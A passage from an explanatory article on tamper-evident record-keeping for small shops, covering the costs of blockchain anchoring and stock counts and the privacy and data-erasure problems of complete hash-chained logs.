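| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

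These figures assume particular network fees and an ether price of $2,500, both of which change constantly. Many owners don't need a blockchain, which is most useful when two companies are in a dispute and haven't agreed on who should keep the evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite enough for an owner checking a single shop.

Counting goods is likely to cost more than any of this. If someone charges $20 to count the gift shop's shelf, a weekly count costs about $80 a month, which is more than the $50 of candles that broke. A monthly count would have found the same loss. The owner could count more often if the shop sold jewelry, or if the last count had found something missing.

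### Privacy and the right to erasure

A complete record contains sensitive information, such as customers' names and addresses, private messages, and the prices a business pays. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Google that logs can become targets for attackers. Hashing the details, as Sharif does, doesn't fully protect short, predictable entries, because someone who knows an entry's format can hash every likely value until one matches.

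An auditor can still read encrypted details when needed. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an owner can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But the recorder derives all the keys in a batch from a single key, so anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

Even a log without readable details can reveal information about users. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering a hash shows that an interaction took place at a certain time. The identifier that lets an auditor follow an order from one service to the next also lets the services link a user's activities.

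Data protection law can require a business to erase a customer's data, which is a problem for a chain that reveals every deletion. Sharif's solution is to replace the entry's content with a marker, while keeping the entry's original hash and its place in the chain. An auditor can then see that an entry existed and why it is gone.

Erasing a customer's entire entry would remove information needed to work out the net effect. If a gift shop did this, it would lose the record of one basket leaving and $35 arriving, and the next count would show an unexplained basket missing. The shop can avoid this by storing customers' details separately from the quantities, so that it can delete a name and address and still know how many baskets it sold.
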